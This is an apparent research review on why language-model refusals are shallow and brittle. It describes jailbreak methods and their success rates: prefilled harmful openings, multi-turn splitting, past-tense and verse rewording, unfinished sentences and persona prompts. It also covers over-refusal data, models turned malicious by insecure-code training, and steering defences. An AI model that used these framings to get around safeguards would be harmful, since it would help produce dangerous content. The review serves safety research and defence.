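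Wei and colleagues could not see the companies' training data, so they had to infer what it left out. Developers have since trained their models against many of these framings. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *SHALLOWDEFEND* that models now refuse direct harmful requests very reliably but are much weaker when someone spreads the request over several messages. On five sets of such conversations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave a safe reply 59.9% of the time on average, and Qwen3-8B 46.1%. This looks like another case of mismatched generalisation, involving conversations rather than encodings. Safety training can also miss simple changes in wording, since later work found that putting a request in the past tense could be enough to get around it.

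### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that a safety-trained model's predictions differ from its base model's mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. They called this shallow safety alignment.

To measure it, they took 330 harmful requests and used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. They gave a base model and its safety-trained version the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and compared the two models' predictions for token k. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

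D(k) = Σᵥ A(v) · log [A(v) / B(v)]

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, A(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v as token k, and B(v) is the probability that the base model gives to it. D(k) is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it is large when the safety-trained model gives high probability to tokens that are improbable under the base model.

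Suppose a reply can continue only with a refusal or an answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence between the models is 2.65. If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, it is 0.02. On Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens of the harmful answers than for later ones.

Qi and colleagues then showed how much the opening alone can do. The chat version of Llama 2 started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. The researchers supplied openings like these to the base models, which had no safety training, and let them write the rest. GPT-4 judged how many of the replies were harmful:

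| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the safety-trained versions gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Five words of refusal made a base model look almost as safe. This is the context effect from the mixture account in reverse, because in pretraining text, someone who apologises and declines does not usually go on to give the instructions. The experiment proves only that changing the opening would be enough to make a model look this safe, while the KL measurements are the evidence that safety training mostly changed the opening.

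A simple factorisation shows why the harmful answer survives:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Safety training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making the model less likely to start one, without changing how likely it is to continue one. The model would therefore still continue a harmful answer that had already begun.

The researchers tested this by supplying the beginning of the harmful answer instead. The chat version of Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases after five tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty, which is not far below the base model's 68.6%. Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, which fits the KL measurements.

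Limiting changes to the first few tokens of the chat model's replies helped preserve its safety during further training. When Qi and colleagues trained the model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate reached only 4.6% when they penalised changes to the model's predictions, much more strongly for the first five tokens than for later ones. Even training the model to summarise conversations raised the rate to 23.4% without the penalty, compared with 3.2% with it.

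A framing therefore only has to make some other opening more probable than a refusal, however long the full refusal would have been. A request for a story does this easily, because stories rarely begin with an apology. Once the response has begun another way, the associations from pretraining can determine most of what follows.

Depth is only part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on a mix of ordinary requests and 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. Its rate of harmful continuations after forty tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, but the success rate of adversarial suffixes only fell by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could still redirect a model trained in a similar way.

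### Why training settles on the opening

Supervised training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, because each token of the target answer adds −log P to the loss, where P is the probability the model gave that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, that word adds 4.6 to the loss, while a later word with a probability of 95% adds 0.05. The base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well once it has the opening, so training has little to correct there.

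Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the size of that token's gradient is at most a constant times √(2ε). For a probability of 99%, √(2ε) is about 0.14, so the token contributes little to training. But when they measured these probabilities on two Llama base models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off nearer to 50%. At 50%, √(2ε) is 1, so the bound no longer shows that the token contributes little. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the theorem's assumption.

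The training examples also teach refusal mainly at the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues point out that people writing model answers would not normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, so supervised training contains few examples of this. In RLHF, the model learns from its own replies. Once it opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalises what would come next. Preference data may have the same bias. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that what distinguishes preferred replies is often concentrated in the early tokens.

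Other papers explain the weak signal differently. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that early tokens influence the prediction of every token after them, so they receive training signal from many parts of the reply, while later tokens receive less. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) claims to prove that the signal concentrates where a reply's harmfulness is decided and vanishes beyond that point.

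Diffusion language models help distinguish between these explanations because they can fill in the tokens of a reply in any order. *A2D* (2025) applied the KL test to such models and found that the divergence still faded in later steps, whatever the order. An explanation that depends on left-to-right writing cannot account for this result. The accounts of Lyu and colleagues and of Young might still apply, since the first tokens a diffusion model fills in could also determine whether it refuses, wherever they appear in the reply.

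### What the model may still recognise

A low divergence late in a reply means that safety training has barely changed the model's predictions there, but the model may still represent the request as harmful. A defence called Any-Depth Alignment draws on the idea that this information remains available deep into the reply and the model fails to act on it.

Several results support this view. Even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 did not continue harmfully in 43% of cases. Lyu and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found that the first words of a safety disclaimer often remain among the most probable next tokens during a jailbreak, even when the model does not output them. They also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. This distinction matters for interpreting the refusal direction in a model's activations.

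Ma and colleagues tested this more directly by telling a model to assess the user's intent, write down whether it would comply or refuse, and only then reply. Before any further training, this raised Qwen3-8B's average rate of safe replies on the multi-turn attacks from 46.1% to 71.8%. Since the model's parameters were the same, it must already have been able to recognise many harmful requests that it would otherwise have answered. But part of the gain was extra caution, because its over-refusal rate on one set of harmless requests rose from 15.6% to 37.9%. The same instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's rate of safe replies only from 59.9% to 66.3%.

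The two views are compatible if safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests but to act on this mainly at the start of its reply. A framing that changes how the reply begins would then succeed even though the model still represents the request as harmful. This explanation would not account for framings that hide the harm itself, as a long series of innocent-looking questions might.

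### Are newer models still shallow?

The pattern seen in Llama 2 also appears in Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024. Bach and colleagues measured a KL divergence between the base and safety-trained models of about 1.8 at the start of the reply and about 0.5 later on. When they supplied four tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 47.5% of the time. They found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the safety-trained one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. KL divergence reflects differences in style as well as safety, so a high value late in a reply does not prove that the model would refuse there.

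This matters for *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which makes the clearest claim of deep alignment so far. It presents a safety-training method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The trained model's divergence from its base model stayed high throughout the response on a safety dataset, but stayed low on general questions. This contrast makes it less likely that training changed only the model's style, and shows that shallow alignment is not inevitable. But the method was designed to prevent shallow alignment and is not the training that most models receive.

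In a model that reasons before it answers, whether the reply is safe may be decided at a different point. Ma and colleagues trained their models to make better decisions in the assess-and-decide format, and compared each with the same model before that training. The two versions diverged throughout the assessment, most of all near the written decision, and the difference faded during the reply. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe every time, even in the model without this training. When they removed the decision step from training, the model did worse against human-written attacks than the original model without any defence. Safety still depended on a short stretch of text, but that text now came after some reasoning about the request.

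*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models and settings but does not establish that post-training changes only style. The selection is narrow because calculating the divergence requires the full next-token probabilities of both the base model and its safety-trained version, which outside researchers can get only when a developer releases both models. Most of the published measurements therefore come from open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, and we cannot infer from them how deep safety training goes in the strongest closed models.

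## What surface features does refusal depend on?

If safety training mainly changes how a reply begins, something in the request must determine whether the reply begins with a refusal. Ideally, this would be the harm an answer could do. But a model learns to refuse from examples, and harmful requests share many words and ideas with harmless ones. If the model learns to associate these words and ideas with refusing, it will refuse some harmless requests and may answer harmful ones that lack them.

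### Harmless content that sets off a refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, including the generic opening "Can you help me" and the harmless mentions of making a video and endorsing a product. Each of these harmless parts can then become a refusal cue, a surface feature that the model has learned to associate with refusing whether or not the request is harmful.

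To find these cues, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request with as few changes as possible, keeping those events and removing the harm. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten request, they started again. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely.

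GPT-4o then wrote three looser versions of each harmless request. One kept every object and action but changed the wording, another could drop one object or action, and the loosest could drop several. In the filing-cabinet example, the loosest version asked how to obtain documents safely in an office.

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refused anything, on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with answers. A number α between 0 and 1 set the balance:

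loss = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on ordinary answers)

These are the shares of the harmless requests that the model refused:

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same content in new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several elements may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

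With α at 1, the model learns only from refusals and refuses nearly everything, so the last column is little help in identifying particular cues. With α at 0.2, the refusal rate falls as the content moves away from the training requests. Changing only the wording hardly affects the rate, which suggests that refusal depends more on the objects and actions a request mentions than on its exact phrasing.

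The researchers also looked for this pattern in the activations of Llama 2, again after safety training. They compared ordinary requests from the Koala benchmark with the cues at the last token, averaging over layer 15 and later layers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Refused requests were more similar to their nearest cues than answered requests were to theirs, whether the comparison used the nearest five cues or the nearest twenty. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether the refusals changed.

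The proposed remedy is to train the model to answer the harmless versions while it learns to refuse the harmful ones. On the uncensored Llama 3, training with 248 such examples led to fewer refusals than training with about 22,000 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. The refusal rate was 21.1% instead of 57.2% on Koala, and 1.0% instead of 95.8% on school maths problems. However, the model answered 8.0% of the direct harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 1.4%.

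Xue and colleagues write that the remedy brings over-refusal below its level before safety training, but their results contradict this. Before safety training, the same model refused only 5.0% of the Koala requests, and its refusal rate was higher after the remedy on Koala and the other four harmless benchmarks. The remedy is also compared with a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems, which is an easy baseline to beat.

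When the researchers replaced the 248 harmless examples with versions that matched the harmful ones less closely, the refusal rate on Koala rose back to between 54.6% and 60.3%, about as high as with Alpaca. Harmless examples apparently help only if they share most of their content with the harmful ones, because the model can then reduce its loss only by learning what distinguishes the two.

### Why refusal spreads to similar requests

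*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers a mathematical account of this spread. All prompts share the same parameters, so a training step on one prompt also changes the model's predictions for others. For a small step, the change is approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here x is the training prompt, y is its target answer, x′ is another prompt, and η is the learning rate. G describes how the loss on the training example changes with the raw score the model gives each token, and A converts changes in these scores into changes in log probability. K measures how much a parameter change that alters the scores for x also alters the scores for x′. The paper applies the formula only to the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses. If y is a refusal, training on it makes the model more likely to refuse x′, roughly in proportion to K.

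The experiments used 25 toxic prompts, 25 ordinary ones and 25 harmless ones that look toxic, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. K stayed high between the toxic and toxic-looking prompts throughout safety training, so the model was learning to refuse without learning to distinguish them. After training on 20,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 toxic ones, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, but also more than 20% of the toxic-looking ones. In the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probability of a refusal temporarily reached about 10% even for a question about how hurricanes form.

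To fix this, the paper adds a stage before safety training that pushes the activations of toxic prompts away from those of prompts that only look toxic. This addresses the same problem as Xue and colleagues' matched examples, but acts directly on the model's internal representations.

The formula may also explain jailbreaks, although the paper does not measure K for them. If K, the model's measure of similarity, is small between a harmful request and a reworded version, learning to refuse the original will do little to make the model refuse the rewording. Over-refusal and jailbreaks would then both happen because the model's measure of similarity differs from ours. People can easily tell killing a process from killing a neighbour, and they know that a question means much the same in verse as in prose. After refusal training, a model can still refuse a question about killing a process and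 answer a harmful question written in verse.

### The task around the words

Suspicious words alone are not enough to predict when a model will refuse, because the task also matters. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused to translate some sentences, or to say whether their tone was positive or negative, because the sentences sounded dangerous. The researchers collected 28 such refusals in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis, but found none in deciphering or in answering questions from supplied documents, though these tasks used different texts.

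Inside the model, over-refused requests lay among the answered requests for the same task rather than resembling refused harmful requests, which suggests that refusals don't all have the same cause. Maskey and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. The tasks were clearly separate by layer 12, with a score of 0.45. Within a task, the score for refused against answered requests never rose above about 0.17.

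The researchers then removed the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that changes the chance of refusal when added or removed. They had calculated it from harmful requests that the model refused. Removing it reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it reduced correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. A correction specific to each task eliminated over-refusal but still reduced correct refusals to 30%. Over-refusal therefore seems to share part of its mechanism with correct refusal while also depending on the task.

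The evidence is limited to 48 over-refusals, and most of the analysis concerns one model. The definition of over-refusal is also debatable. Maskey and colleagues count any refusal of a harmless task, such as translation, even when the text itself is dangerous. But a model that declines to translate instructions for making a poison gas may be doing what its developers intended.

### Changing the tense

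Rewording a harmful request can remove refusal cues without changing much of what it asks for. If the model then answers, it may be because the new form is associated with harmless text, as a question about the past might suggest a history book. The answer may instead be another case of mismatched generalisation, where safety training didn't cover the new form. In that case, any equally unfamiliar form should work about as well.

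Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They made up to 20 attempts at each request, with a fresh rewrite every time, and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one reply to be a jailbreak. They repeated the experiment with the future tense:

| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
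|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |

These rates are partly due to allowing twenty attempts per request, but a single past-tense attempt still succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The rates also depend on the judge, as the 88% rate was 65% when Llama 3 70B judged the responses.

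The future tense is a useful control for the past tense because both turn instructions into questions and move them away from the present. The future tense's lower success rate fits the idea that models treat questions about the past as harmless history, while a question about the future sounds more like a plan. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the companies' training data may include more examples of harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, which outsiders cannot check.

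Success also depended on the subject of the request. For most models, past-tense questions about hacking, fraud and economic harm almost always worked, while those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content worked less often. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the second group contains more telltale words. If so, changing the tense leaves some refusal cues in place.

Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests in the past tense can stop the past-tense attack, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. When the refusal examples made up 2% of the data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% of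 the data, the success rate fell to zero, but the model refused 22% of the borderline requests. At 30%, it refused 61% of them.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that past-tense requests were outside the distribution of refusal examples. Training on refusals of such requests fixed the problem, as would be expected if they were right. But the model may instead have associated the past with harmless text, and enough of these refusals could also outweigh that association.

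The paper also cites evidence against unfamiliarity as the whole explanation. In several studies, refusal training in English carried over to other languages, so models can refuse requests that look very different from the training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that models represent a concept similarly in different languages but represent past and present differently. They did not test this.

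The past tense also worked for 84% of requests on OpenAI's o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, both early reasoning models. In successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning included the possibility that the request was harmful, but the model often answered because the question was historical. This looks like the effect of a learned association with harmless text. However, a model's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer, and many of the replies were too general to be of much use to an attacker.

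These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since had two years to add past-tense examples to their training data, so the results are better evidence of how refusal generalises than of what current assistants will answer.

### Poems and missing words

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse and report success rates from 0.6% to 77% across 25 later models. To learn why verse can work, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*. The model gave unsafe replies to 10.4% of about 1,200 harmful requests in prose and to 46.9% of the same requests in verse.

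The researchers tested poetic devices such as alliteration, unusual word order, rhyme, metre and metaphor, both alone and in combination. For each test, they took 30 poems that had drawn unsafe answers, each paired with a prose request that the model had refused. They removed the device from the poems and added it to the prose. On average, this changed whether the reply was safe in only about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme made the model refuse five of the 30 poems, and adding it made the model answer seven of the 30 prose requests unsafely.

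Even in those seven cases, rhyme was not the cause. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that models typically learn to refuse with less explicit synonyms. Moving the harmful terms from the prose requests into the poems consistently changed the outcomes, whereas substituting fairly neutral words did not.

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that poems jailbreak models because stylistic irregularities accumulate and explicit vocabulary disappears. The evidence for vocabulary is stronger because they tested it with a direct intervention that worked in both directions, although they give no success rate. Their main illustration of accumulation is a single poem that kept working until they had removed nearly all of its devices. A sample of 30 pairs is also too small to rule out modest effects from particular devices.

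These findings favour the coverage reading. It seems more likely that rewriting requests as poems removed the cues that refusal depended on than that the model associates verse with harmless content. If that association were the cause, adding rhyme should have helped even when the explicit words stayed in place. The poems also asked for answers that were not in verse, so the model was not simply continuing a poem.

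The model processed poems and prose differently. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded its attention weights for the earlier tokens and summarised them as 72 numbers per request. A simple classifier using these numbers distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Similar classifiers predicted whether a reply would be safe with only 67.3% accuracy for prose and 65.8% for poems.

Poems and prose may have been easy to tell apart, since punctuation influenced the classifier most. Attention weights predicted safety weakly, but they are only part of the model's computation, so this does not prove that the model failed to recognise harm. Still, these results make it unlikely that the poems worked because the model mistook them for ordinary prose.

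### Sentences that stop halfway

Refusal can also depend on whether the request is grammatically complete. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) compared 210 harmful questions with versions that add an unfinished sentence. Every model tested, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, gave harmful replies more often to the incomplete versions, though the more recent models resisted both kinds of prompt better. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful if their judge scored the reply above zero for harmfulness, which is a low threshold.

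The models tended to finish the sentence before refusing. This makes sense for a next-token predictor, because an apology is more likely to begin a reply than to continue someone else's half-finished sentence. When the researchers told the models to keep the sentence going, the models refused even later. The researchers found individual units whose activations tracked the end of a sentence. Doubling these activations led to more immediate refusals, while quadrupling them made the models produce unrelated text.

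The opening of the unfinished sentence made a large difference. Kim and colleagues tried nine kinds of opening, and those that lead into a method or a numbered procedure worked best as jailbreaks. Openings that introduce a hypothetical case or a correction were safer than the complete question.

The differences between the nine openings suggest that refusal depends partly on the kind of text that usually follows each one. If unfinished requests succeeded only because safety training had not covered them, all nine openings should have weakened refusal to some extent. The start of a procedure is normally followed by a step, whereas a correction gives the model a natural way to change course. Another possible explanation for the hypothetical openings is that developers trained their models to refuse them, since hypothetical framings are a familiar kind of jailbreak.

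Kim and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse immediately after some of the openings. The model clearly improved on only one of these, the opening that introduces a method. It also improved on numbered steps, which were left out of the training data, but on most of the other left-out openings it changed little or became more vulnerable. The model seems to have learned particular phrases as new refusal cues, without learning to refuse unfinished harmful requests in general.

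The researchers suggest that distinctive phrases are easier to learn as cues than common ones, such as the words that introduce an example. A common phrase appears in so much harmless text that it is a weak sign of whether to refuse. After the same kind of training, Qwen3-4B produced harmful text more often than before. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in style, since Qwen3 usually reinterprets a harmful request in a safe way instead of refusing it outright.

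### Familiar framings in 2026 models

Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, tested four 2026 models on a milder kind of request. Each prompt contained a claim, such as who won the 2022 football World Cup, and asked for a reply that avoids engaging with it. Most prompts named a fallacy to use: raising someone else's wrongdoing, attacking the speaker, or changing the subject. Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 prompt templates and sampled every combination five times per model, which produced nearly 24,000 replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 hardly ever refused. The other two models refused at these rates:

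| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| For a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| With a stated intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| As a debate coach, for students | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Choice of three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| No fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| No fallacy named, political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

Changing the claim made much less difference. Averaged over all models and prompts, refusal rates for the 80 claims ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%. Kanke takes this as evidence that refusal depends on surface features of the request, in line with Xue and colleagues.

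The framings also change more than a request's surface features. A stated intent to manipulate is a good reason to refuse, and a real campaign could use a fallacy. Many of the claims are harmless facts or opinions, so a model that judged only the likely harm might also treat them similarly. Claude's refusals did depend somewhat on the claim, since it refused 54.3% of requests about true claims and 38.7% of those about contested ones.

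The replies also differed in ways that the low refusal rates don't show. Under the coach framing, each model named the fallacy it had used in 89% to 99% of its replies, as a teaching example should. Claude rarely refused when it could choose a fallacy, but 75.5% of those replies included disclaimers that undercut the argument. Two judge models did all the scoring. They almost always agreed on refusals, but no human checked their labels.

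DeflectBench still helps separate the two readings, because its coach framing asks for classroom examples, which is a common kind of request. A gap in the coverage of safety training is therefore a poor explanation for why these requests get fewer refusals than plain ones. An association between teaching and acceptable answers explains this better. Models could have learned it in pretraining, where textbooks quote bad arguments to explain them, or from developers who deliberately trained them to help teachers.

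Post-training must explain at least some of the pattern, because models from different companies responded very differently to the same words. When the prompt named neither a fallacy nor a campaign, Claude refused about two thirds of the time and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

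## Why do roles and earlier dialogue change what a model will say?

In DeflectBench, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly ever refused to write a bad argument when the prompt cast them as a debate coach. A role indicates who is speaking, and a debate coach would normally give examples of bad arguments. If the assistant is also a character that the model has learned to write, a role might replace it with another character who would normally write what the assistant refuses to write.

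### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call this view of assistants the persona selection model. Post-training selects one of the many personas learned in pretraining and refines it into the Assistant, and the model writes this character's side of every conversation. The theory also predicts that training a model to give a certain answer to a request will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, even in other conversations.

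This explains a surprising result from Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is probably malicious in other ways. But if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model doesn't become malicious in general. This is good evidence for the theory because the code is the same in both cases and only what it implies about the writer changes.

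A character's name can also make a model behave like that character. Berglund and colleagues (cited by Marks and colleagues) trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown it answering in German.

Activations also provide evidence. One activation pattern in GPT-4o appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and strengthening or weakening it makes the model's replies more or less malicious. Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as "evil", and activations shift along them in response to system prompts, examples and further training. A role in a prompt may therefore change a model's behaviour through some of the same representations that training changes. However, Marks and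 colleagues warn that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their own theory look stronger than it is.

Some behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes in its reasoning, no at the start of its answer, and then yes again. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to portray a coherent Assistant and failed. They may be right, but their explanation makes the theory harder to refute, because any behaviour that seems out of character could be explained as a failed portrayal.

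### What else post-training might add

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does. In the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to its characters, though post-training may add something simple, such as a filter on sexual content. In the router view, post-training also creates a mechanism that chooses between characters and could serve a purpose none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. In the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. Another human-like character might also be playing the Assistant, or the Assistant might be part of a story in which it eventually turns bad.

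If refusal is only part of the Assistant's character, a jailbreak that gives the model a different character should remove it. If post-training has instead added a filter that applies to every character, a new role should make less difference.

Marks and colleagues tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues text that did not come from the Assistant. When they gave it an unfinished list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in the text, the model always changed the subject. In another test, it had to continue a message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model gave the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

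Refusal therefore probably isn't just a trait of one character, at least for extremely dangerous content. Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found features specific to post-trained models, including some related to refusal. In one study, these features made up less than 1% of the total. Their coin result could still fit the operating system view if the Assistant's preferences leak into other text. They see little sign of hidden goals in ordinary text without chat formatting. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a programming file.

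### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Jack Lindsey co-wrote both this paper and *The Persona Selection Model*, so the two papers are not independent, but the experiments could have contradicted the second paper's theory.

The researchers listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and consultant, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to write five system prompts for each. The model being studied answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, including one about people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted the replies by how fully they expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not express it. To get a vector for each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining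 replies, usually at a middle layer. They also recorded 1,200 replies from the model behaving normally.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end of the first direction, and roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was only 3% of the full range from one end of this direction. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle.

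Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more simply:

v = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

When the researchers used v to steer the models away from the Assistant, the models became more likely to take on another identity. When they gave Qwen the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba. After steering, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

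The axis also affected base models. The researchers took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed sentences about their job. Steering made the completions mention therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. This supports the claim that post-training selected a kind of character already present in the base model, although associations such as being an AI seem to have come later.

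### How a conversation moves along the axis

To see how models move along the axis during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though the simulated users were not trying to jailbreak them. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

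Where a reply fell on the axis seemed to depend more on the latest user message than on earlier drift. That message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because they influence what the user says next.

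Ordinary requests can even return a model to its Assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker involved in insider trading and answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for general explanations, and the model moved back towards the Assistant end. It refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

The researchers also tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated opening questions, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The model's position after its first reply correlated with its rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but those further away did not always give them. The angel and demon roles were about equally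 far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This fits the idea of learned associations, because moving away from the Assistant role makes harmful content possible, but the new role influences how likely it is.

### Steering against role-play jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues tested the axis on 1,100 jailbreak attempts from a dataset by Shah and colleagues, covering 44 categories of harm. Each attempt paired a harmful question with a system prompt that gave the model a persona likely to answer it. The three models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of the questions without the persona and to 65.3–88.5% with it. The judge model agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 replies.

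Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but more often the model answered with harmless advice. For instance, when the persona was an environmental extremist, Llama suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Steering away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks slightly more successful.

Adding the same vector to every activation also changes replies that were already safe. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which acts only if an activation falls below a chosen level on the axis:

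h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along that axis, and τ is the minimum allowed position. If τ is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 10. If the position is 12, the formula leaves h unchanged.

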